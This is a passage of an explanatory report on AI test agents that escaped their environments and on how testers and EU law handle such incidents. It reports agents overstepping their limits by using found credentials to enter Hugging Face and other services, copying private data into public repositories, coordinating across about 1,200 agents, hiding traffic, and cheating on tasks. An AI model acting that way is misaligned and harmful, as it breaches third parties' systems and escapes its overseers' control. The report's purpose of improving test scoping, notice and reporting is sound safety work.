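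In July OpenAI said the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other tests. It promised to notify the services' owners, so the customers whose credentials the agents used would hear about it only if the services told them.

In November 2026, an outside researcher's agent left its test environment and reached customer data at WorkOS, which sells sign-in tools to software companies. The researcher operated the agent and could stop it. The company could only cut off the agent's access, and WorkOS's customers could do neither.

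Who found out first would depend on whether the researcher was watching the run. Even if WorkOS was told at once, the message could have come from a thief posing as a researcher, so it would be sensible to cut off the access before checking the explanation.

Permission to test a company's product doesn't normally include permission to read its customers' data. If an agent reads that data, the researcher should stop the run, tell the company which records the agent opened, and agree with the company on how to preserve the evidence and delete any copies. The company then has to tell the customers, who had no part in the test.

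### Rules to settle before a test

Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, compares the break-in at Hugging Face with three incidents at Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests, the prompt described the environment as an offline simulation, but the environment had a live internet connection and the models entered real organisations' systems. Siddik recommends writing down the test's scope, listing every tool, credential and network path, checking the paths before the run, keeping records, and deciding who will pause the test and notify others.

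A **written scope** should list the systems and accounts the agent may use, and forbid it to use any other credential it finds. The scope is mainly for the people running the test, so they know when to stop it. Some OpenAI agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway, so the agent's instructions can't be the only barrier.

**Network limits outside the agent.** Before the run, a tester should try to reach an outside address from the agent's environment. This check would probably have revealed Anthropic's live connection within a minute, but it would have missed OpenAI's problem, because escape depended on a flaw nobody knew about. OpenAI now uses two independent layers of network control, so a single flaw should no longer be enough to let an agent out. Internal services that the agents share should be checked as carefully as the internet connection,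 and each run should have its own credentials.

A named person who can end the runs should be available throughout, including at weekends. The channel for outside complaints that Nelson and colleagues recommend is less reliable here, because the agents hid much of their traffic behind other public services and a victim may be unable to tell who is running them.

On 10 July, an agent shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials, almost 19 hours before the first theft of internal credentials from Hugging Face. If someone at OpenAI had been watching the runs live, they could have stopped them and warned Hugging Face in that time. Revoking the 14 credentials alone might not have been enough, because the flaws in the dataset software would have remained.

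**A notice procedure.** The company should decide in advance what requires a notice, who sends it and how soon. A limit of 24 hours after the first good evidence would be reasonable, even if many details are still missing. The notice should include:

- the times of the first and last known access
- the addresses and accounts the agent used
- any credentials it found, especially ones that may still work
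- the data it read or copied, and where the copies are now
- whether the runs have stopped, and whom to call

OpenAI's agents placed some of Hugging Face's private data in public repositories, where a stranger could have found it. So even when an intruder turns out to be a test agent, the victim's data may not be safe if the agent left copies elsewhere.

Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Testers can also reduce cheating by checking that each task has a solution and by letting an agent report that it is stuck and end the run. The other controls are still needed, because an agent may also cheat on a task that is merely difficult.

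These measures slow research down, as OpenAI said of the restrictions it introduced in July. A company needs all of them when it removes a model's safeguards and asks it to attack software, but it doesn't need all of them to test whether an agent can sort invoices.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

Three EU laws could require a report. The NIS2 directive covers the security of important services, the DORA regulation covers the digital resilience of financial firms, and Article 73 of the AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems.

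| Law | Who must report | Trigger | First deadline | Application date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Organisations in listed sectors, including cloud services, health and public administration | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable harm to others | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours | 18 October 2024, through national laws |
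| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major incident affecting their computer systems | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it | 17 January 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious harm, such as injury or disruption of critical infrastructure | Usually within 15 days | 2 August 2026 |

Under NIS2 and DORA, the organisation whose systems are affected generally has to report the incident. If a test agent entered an EU hospital's network, the hospital would have to report a significant incident to the authorities, while the company that ran the agent might not have to report anything. An accident can still be reportable, because an early warning under NIS2 must indicate whether the hospital suspects an unlawful or malicious act.

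The victim's reporting deadline also depends on when the victim learns of the intrusion. If the operator waits a month to tell a hospital that had noticed nothing, the hospital will report a month late through no fault of its own. A bank has the same problem when an agent reaches data held by its sign-in vendor.

Article 73 places the duty on the AI provider, but it is poorly suited to these incidents. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that it applies only when there is harm as the Act defines it. A break-in that exposes credentials but injures nobody and disrupts nothing important may not qualify. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some uses and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 73 already applies, but until then it may cover few systems, and probably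 not an internal research model.

A separate duty, more relevant to OpenAI, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI's research prototype was never for sale, so it is unclear whether the duty would cover it, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, also took part in the attack.

None of these duties requires the operator of a test agent to warn the organisation the agent entered. Until the law changes, whether that organisation is warned promptly will depend largely on contracts and testers' own procedures.

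### What a report on an agent should contain

Even a report filed quickly may leave out what an investigator needs. Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts and found that no reporting standard exists for security incidents involving agents. Existing forms suit a single faulty answer or a flaw in one piece of software, but an incident involving an agent may develop over hundreds of steps, through tools and other agents that the first agent selected.

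Most of the information they want overlaps with the evidence CoSAI and the Five Eyes agencies recommend keeping. Their most useful addition is to record both what the designers intended and what actually happened:

| Subject | Intended | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The agent works on one assigned task | Agents took assignments from other agents |
| Tools | A package service for installing software | Agents also used the service to exchange messages and reach the internet |
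| Structure | Separate agents | About 1,200 agents in contact with one another |

A report needs both columns, because the first alone would make the test look safe and the second alone might not show which barrier had failed.

The paper is mainly about agents that an attacker has compromised, so the break-in at Hugging Face is slightly outside its scope. Security reports usually assume that an attacker has harmed the system's owner, but OpenAI's system harmed someone else, and no attacker was involved. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that their description of an agent could still be used for such cases.

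They also find EU logging rules too vague. The AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems to be created and kept for at least six months, but it doesn't specify that the logs must cover tool calls, changes to memory or tasks that one agent passes to another. Six months may also be too short if an attacker alters an agent's memory gradually.

Fuller reports can expose trade secrets and personal data. Companies may also report less if every admission leads to punishment. Pustozerova and colleagues point to aviation, where EU law requires certain occurrences to be reported but also requires identifying details to be removed and protects the people who report. Wijk and colleagues had a similar worry, and admit that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators.

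Protecting a pilot who reports a mistake is easier to justify than protecting a company that waited weeks to warn a victim. A fair scheme could be lenient about the original error but strict about delay in warning the victim. It would also need to separate a short warning, which the victim receives within a day, from a detailed technical report, which may take a month.
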